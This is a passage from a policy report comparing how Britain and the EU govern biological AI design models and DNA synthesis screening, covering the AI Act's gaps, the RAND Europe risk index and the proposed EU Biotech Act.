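A company would rarely know enough to move the virologist's case from the first row to the second. It can see what the user types, but a detailed plan may describe work that nobody has begun. Anthropic inferred from research data that the bird flu scientist's group probably had access to the virus. Such a detail could justify a quick check by the national authorities, but it would be weak grounds for an EU-wide alert.

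An early alert could also do harm. The system reaches health authorities in every member state, so it is a poor place to share details of a suspected weapons project. A suspect might learn of the investigation, and other people might learn which virus to study. If the warning was wrong, officials might take the next one less seriously.

Starting with a confidential message to the country concerned is usually better. If its inspectors found that the virologist had an altered virus and poor safety equipment, the country could then enter an alert with facts useful to doctors, such as the symptoms and the tests that would detect the virus. If the inspectors found a properly run vaccine project, nobody else would need to know.

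### The link with Britain

Under the 2020 Trade and Cooperation Agreement, the EU can grant Britain access to its Early Warning and Response System for a particular health threat after a written request. UKHSA and ECDC signed a memorandum of understanding in December 2021, under which they share information and expertise on infectious disease.

These arrangements would be useful after a release. If British hospitals found patients with an altered bird flu virus, UKHSA could tell ECDC what it knew about the symptoms, and both agencies could compare genetic data. Britain would still be outside the EU's joint purchasing of countermeasures, which EU rules open to candidate countries, members of the European Free Trade Association, and even Andorra and the Vatican.

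The link between UKHSA and ECDC is less suitable for sharing results from model tests. AISI would have to share a finding with UKHSA, which may have few people cleared to read it. UKHSA would send it to ECDC, which would have to pass it to the AI Office. Each step would add delay and give someone a reason to remove details. It would be faster for AISI to contact the AI Office directly, if its agreements with the companies allowed that. The two health agencies could join the discussion when they had a disease to assess.

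## Biological design models and DNA synthesis

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models do not cover many biological design models. Governments can also intervene later, when someone orders the DNA needed to turn a design into physical material. Neither British nor EU-wide law yet requires DNA suppliers to check what they sell and to whom, but the European Commission has proposed a law that would.

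### How design models differ from chatbots

A design model usually works with biological sequences, written as strings of letters, rather than questions in words. The user has to know what to ask for, prepare the data and judge the result. Many sources use the broader term "biological tools". *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a briefing from the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, also applies the term to specialised analytical software and parts of automated workflows.

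Safeguards for chatbots do not transfer easily to biological design models. A chatbot can refuse a request because the user's words reveal a harmful purpose, but a design model may receive only a sequence, and a vaccine developer and an attacker could submit the same one. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that most design models are open-source and lack safeguards. Developers cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

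Biological design models still help with only part of an attack. The House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Engineering biology* (2024) records Sophie Rose's view that a tool's prediction about a virus gives an attacker one useful piece of information, but the attacker must still complete every other step. She did not expect someone with an undergraduate biology degree to be able to do so at that time. A US National Academies report, summarised in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), found that biological models had limited ability to predict how an organism causes disease. In spring 2026, NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, described progress since the winter as steady and incremental, with further improvements in protein design.

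Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) told Transformer that he expected people to send biology questions to AI agents, which would run several specialist tools and explain the results in plain language. Testing a chatbot and a design model separately could miss what they can do together.

### Why many fall outside the AI Act's duties

To count as general-purpose under the AI Act, a model must be able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A protein model trained with 10^24 operations would exceed the compute threshold but not meet the output requirement, because it produces sequences or structures.

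The guidelines allow exceptions for models that are unusually general, or unusually narrow, for their type. ESM3, the protein model that Qureshi and colleagues want the AI Act to cover, would probably need such an exception. The Commission's power to designate a smaller model as having systemic risk does not solve this problem, because it applies only to general-purpose models.

The European Commission's proposal for a *European Biotech Act*, published in December 2025, warns that AI models used in biology but not covered by the AI Act can pose "different types of systemic biological risks". The warning covers both specialised tools and broader models that users can adapt to many biological tasks, so a biological model could be quite versatile and still fall outside the AI Act.

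The proposal would create an Advisory Group on Biosecurity with up to 25 independent experts in biotechnology, biosecurity, biodefence and AI. The group would monitor biological models and help write guidance for their developers. If it had reasonable grounds to suspect that a model not covered by the AI Act posed a systemic biological risk, it would have to alert the Commission and the member states. Half the members could also issue an alert on their own initiative.

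After an alert, the Commission and the member states would have to take "appropriate measures", which the proposal does not define. The articles on these alerts put no duties on the model's developer and do not provide for fines or a recall. The Commission could propose new rules, but an open-source model might spread widely before they took effect. The article on responding to alerts also cites the wrong paragraph, one about dialogue between scientists, industry and security officials instead of the one that creates the alerts.

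For a model that the AI Act does cover, the Advisory Group would inform the Act's scientific panel, which could then alert the AI Office. The extra step would keep responsibility for AI companies in one place, but it would add delay and could cause confusion when an agent uses a design model, since the Act might cover the agent but not the design model. Because the AI Office would help set up the Advisory Group, it could settle in advance who handles such cases.

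### Who assesses design models in Britain

No British law makes anyone responsible for assessing biological design models. In 2024, CLTR proposed giving much of the job to AISI. *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, by Smith, Rose and colleagues, recommended regular risk assessments based on scientific literature and expert interviews. It also recommended that AISI and the public research funder UKRI support work on technical safeguards, and that DSIT write voluntary guidelines for developers. It argued that it was too early for regulation because neither the risks nor the remedies were well enough understood.

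The proposal described testing the models themselves as impractical at the time, so it did not call for AISI to do so. An expert can often judge a chatbot's answer by reading it, but finding out whether a new protein sequence works may require a laboratory experiment. Suppose two models each propose 100 versions of a harmless enzyme, and software scores both sets equally well. If 30 of the first model's designs work in the laboratory and only 3 of the second's do, the software scores did not reflect a tenfold difference. Reviewing published experiments would cost less than repeating them for every model, but it would miss anything that developers had not published.

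The AI Security Institute (AISI) has since gone further than CLTR suggested. In an undated advertisement, *Research Scientist/Engineer, Biological and Chemical Models*, it sought someone to run advanced biological models and write code to evaluate their abilities in protein design and structure prediction. Its 2026 advertisement for a specialist in biological models and its two October 2026 posts on the subject also suggest that this is now part of its regular work.

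These documents are good evidence that AISI evaluates some design models, but they don't show that it evaluates every important one. The undated advertisement restricted the job to UK nationals with Developed Vetting, so some of the results are probably classified. AISI's lack of legal powers may matter less for design models than for chatbots, because AISI can download open-source models without permission. It cannot, however, make developers withdraw them.

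### The RAND Europe index

The most systematic public assessment came from outside government. In 2025, RAND Europe and CLTR published the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools. The work behind it identified more than 1,000 tools, of which the researchers assessed 57 leading ones. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* gives the results:

| Rating | Tools | Share of the 57 | Meaning |
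|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 13 | 23% | High concern |
| Amber | 15 | 26% | Needs a case-by-case follow-up assessment |
| Neither | 29 | 51% | Not flagged as Red or Amber |

The percentages apply only to the 57 tools that the researchers chose because they were the most advanced. The 23% found to be of high concern is therefore not an estimate for all 1,000 tools.

Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues write in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index accounts for how useful a tool's capabilities would be for misuse, how mature the tool is and how easily people can get it. Availability belongs in the ratings because a powerful model that only its developers can run may be less dangerous than a weaker one that anyone can download. A Red rating is a judgement about potential misuse and does not mean that anyone has used the tool to make something harmful.

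The published index does not name the tools it assessed. This avoids showing attackers which ones to look for, but it also prevents outside scientists from challenging a rating and may leave a university unaware that its own software is rated Red. The researchers could share the names and ratings privately with governments and developers, which would avoid most of the danger of publishing them.

An index also goes out of date as developers release new tools, so RAND is building an observatory that will search for them, sort them with a language model and send the important ones to human experts. RAND will publish summaries and share the detailed assessments with trusted governments. It will also give developers a calculator for estimating the risk of their own models, though it warns that the calculator will not work as a safety certificate. Much of the regular monitoring that CLTR wanted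 from the British government may therefore come from a research organisation that has no power to act on what it finds.

### How DNA screening works

Laboratories routinely order synthetic DNA from specialist companies. Someone with a digital design can send the sequence to a supplier and receive the molecule by post. Screening gives the supplier a chance to stop a dangerous order before shipping it.

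When a DNA supplier screens an order, it checks whether the sequence could be dangerous and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it and a safe place to use it. Checking only the sequence is not enough, because the same sequence may be appropriate for a vaccine laboratory and alarming at a private address. Checking only the customer would be little better, since a respected institution can employ a careless or malicious scientist.

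Rose told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that suppliers did not have to do either. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, promise to follow common screening principles, but companies do not have to join. Piers Millett added that nobody had a full picture of who made synthetic DNA, who resold it and who screened orders. A new international standard for making DNA, published that month, included a short section on security, and he thought it was a good basis for a more detailed standard on screening.

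Voluntary screening gives less protection than its market share suggests. If companies with 80% of the market screen their orders, a typical honest customer's order will probably be checked, but a customer with something to hide can look for a company that doesn't screen. Voluntary screening also puts careful suppliers at a disadvantage, since they pay for checks and turn away business that a competitor may accept.

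### Britain's guidance and the EU proposal

Since 2024, Britain has had voluntary national guidance on screening for suppliers and users of synthetic DNA. In the year to July 2026, officials surveyed both groups to find out how many were following it. The UK government says the findings will inform changes to its approach, but its progress report does not disclose the findings. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether voluntary guidance has worked well enough to make a law unnecessary.

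The government planned to decide by July 2027 whether to make the guidance legally binding. Since DSIT's break-up, it has been unclear which minister will decide. A decision is also due on guidance for organisations that hold large collections of British genomic data, and this could affect what data developers can use to train design models.

The EU proposal is much more detailed. It would apply to "biotechnology products of concern", a short list that includes certain DNA sequences and the machines that can make them. The Commission could update the list as the science changed, with advice from the Advisory Group. Sellers would have to verify a customer's identity and affiliation, assess their need for each purchase and keep records, as White & Case's *EU Biotech Act* explains. They would not be allowed to sell listed products to the general public.

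| | Britain | Proposed EU Biotech Act |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary guidance | Binding, if Parliament and Council adopt it |
| Suspicious orders | No legal duty to screen for them | Seller must refuse them and report them within 24 hours |
| Inspection | Not found | A national authority with power to inspect sites and make test purchases |
| Maximum fine | None for ignoring the guidance | 5% of worldwide annual turnover |
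| Next step | Decision on legislation, planned by July 2027 | Agreement between Parliament and Council |

The same screening duties would apply to universities and researchers who pass listed products to people outside their institution. Sharing within an institution would be exempt. The rules would therefore cover transfers that a law limited to commercial suppliers would miss, but they would mean more paperwork for scientists who now send samples to colleagues abroad with little formality.

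Desktop DNA synthesisers need separate treatment because a laboratory that owns one does not have to order its DNA from a supplier. The Commission would require these machines to screen sequences automatically. It would also stop manufacturers from storing the list of dangerous sequences on a machine in a form users could extract, because an attacker could use the list.

#### Which authorities would act

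A seller's report would include the customer's identity where possible and go to a national contact point that was part of, or directly linked to, the police and the inspection authority. AI companies have no comparable 24-hour duty to report suspicious users. A DNA supplier also has stronger evidence than an AI company, because an order shows that someone is trying to obtain physical material.

The proposal's articles on reporting, inspection and expert advice do not mention HERA or ECDC. Member states could still ask a health agency to help their contact points judge suspicious sequences. At EU level, the Advisory Group would "complement" existing expert groups on health security and could consult other bodies. But the articles do not give ECDC a right to see reports of suspicious orders.

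The member states would coordinate enforcement through a new steering group for health biotechnology, which would also have to promote the industry, much as Britain's DSIT did. The European Parliament's official summary, *European Biotech Act*, lists preventing misuse as one of seven specific aims, most of which concern investment, production and faster innovation. Negotiators who mainly want a more competitive industry may be tempted to weaken the screening rules, although some companies have asked for common rules because the current national differences raise their costs.

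#### Progress of the proposal

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must both agree before the Act becomes law. Health ministers first debated it on 16 June 2026. Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive* reports that they agreed a position that day on a companion directive, which deals with genetically modified microorganisms and the processing of organs. The two laws have similar names, but this position does not cover the Act's screening rules. By autumn there was no public sign that the Council had settled its position on the Act.

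The Commission did not carry out a full impact assessment before making the proposal because it considered the matter too urgent. It published a supporting analysis in May 2026, five months after the proposal (European Commission (2026)). Opponents can fairly criticise this process, but that criticism is a weaker argument against screening itself, which many suppliers already do.

### Controlling models or materials

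The case for concentrating on materials is that a supplier can screen and stop an order whether the customer used a British chatbot, an open-source design model or a textbook. The supplier does not need to know which AI models exist, and better AI does not by itself give anyone a way to turn a file into DNA. Most scientists never order a sequence that would cause concern, so screening should interfere less with research than broad limits on biological software would.

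But some routes to harm do not involve buying DNA. A scientist may already have a dangerous virus in the laboratory, as the bird flu researcher in Anthropic's report probably did, and toxins can come from plants. Screening also depends on recognising dangerous sequences, which is harder when a sequence has no close natural relative, and design models are good at producing such sequences. Suppliers will therefore need better ways to predict what an unfamiliar sequence does, some of which will use the same kind of AI.

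Controls on AI models can take effect earlier than screening of DNA orders and cover more kinds of help. A chatbot can refuse to plan a dangerous experiment whether the user would buy DNA or use a stored sample. For design models, NTI recommends managed access, in which developers rate a tool's risk, offer different functions to different users and check that the users are legitimate. Smith and colleagues suggested that some models could refuse to produce harmful sequences, although research would first have to show that such safeguards work.

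Managed access is most useful for new models, because it can do little about one that thousands of people have already downloaded. It could exclude scientists in poorer countries or small institutions who find it hard to prove their credentials. It can also make it harder for other researchers to check a model's results and build on them. These drawbacks are easier to accept for tools like the 13 that the index rated Red than for the other 44.

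The two controls protect best together. Suppose 100 people try to use AI to obtain a dangerous sequence. If limits on models stop half of them and screening catches 80% of the rest, 10 succeed. If everyone can use an open-source model instead, the limits stop nobody and 20 succeed. Without screening, 50 would succeed with limits on models and 100 without them. The real benefit of combining them would be smaller, because people skilled enough to get past one control are more likely to get past the other.

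RAND recommends a combination of safeguards that includes biological tools and datasets, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). RAND also sees outbreak preparation as a deterrent, since an attack is less attractive if it is likely to fail.

If governments can do only one thing quickly, compulsory DNA screening is a better choice than restricting biological design models. Suppliers already know how to screen, inspectors can check whether they have done so, and screening remains useful if model safeguards fail. Restricting design models requires more evidence about which tools are dangerous and which safeguards work. Governments should start collecting that evidence now, because they will have few options once a dangerous model is public.

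### The technical exchange between Britain and the EU

In the year to July 2026, Britain and the EU held a technical exchange on responsible innovation in engineering biology. The UK government says the exchange was meant to strengthen and align their approaches to biological security, including DNA screening. Its progress report does not name the agencies that attended, or say whether they discussed AI models or what they agreed. The report is therefore evidence that officials were in contact, but not that they have a common policy.

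Britain and the EU have a practical reason to cooperate, because DNA suppliers sell across borders. The proposed EU rules would cover EU suppliers' sales to customers abroad, so a British laboratory ordering from Germany would have to show a legitimate need. If British screening stayed voluntary, the same laboratory might face no check when ordering from a British supplier. The rules would also apply to anyone in the EU who imported a listed product, which should give British exporters a reason to meet the EU standard.

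If Britain and the EU kept different lists of dangerous sequences, a supplier might have to screen each order twice, and a customer refused in one place could try the other. UKHSA and Dstl could help compare the British list with the EU's, and the Advisory Group could do the same in Brussels once it exists. Sharing warnings about customers would be harder. Under the proposed Act, a supplier in France that refused an order from Britain would have to report it, but the articles on reporting do not require the French authorities to tell the British police.
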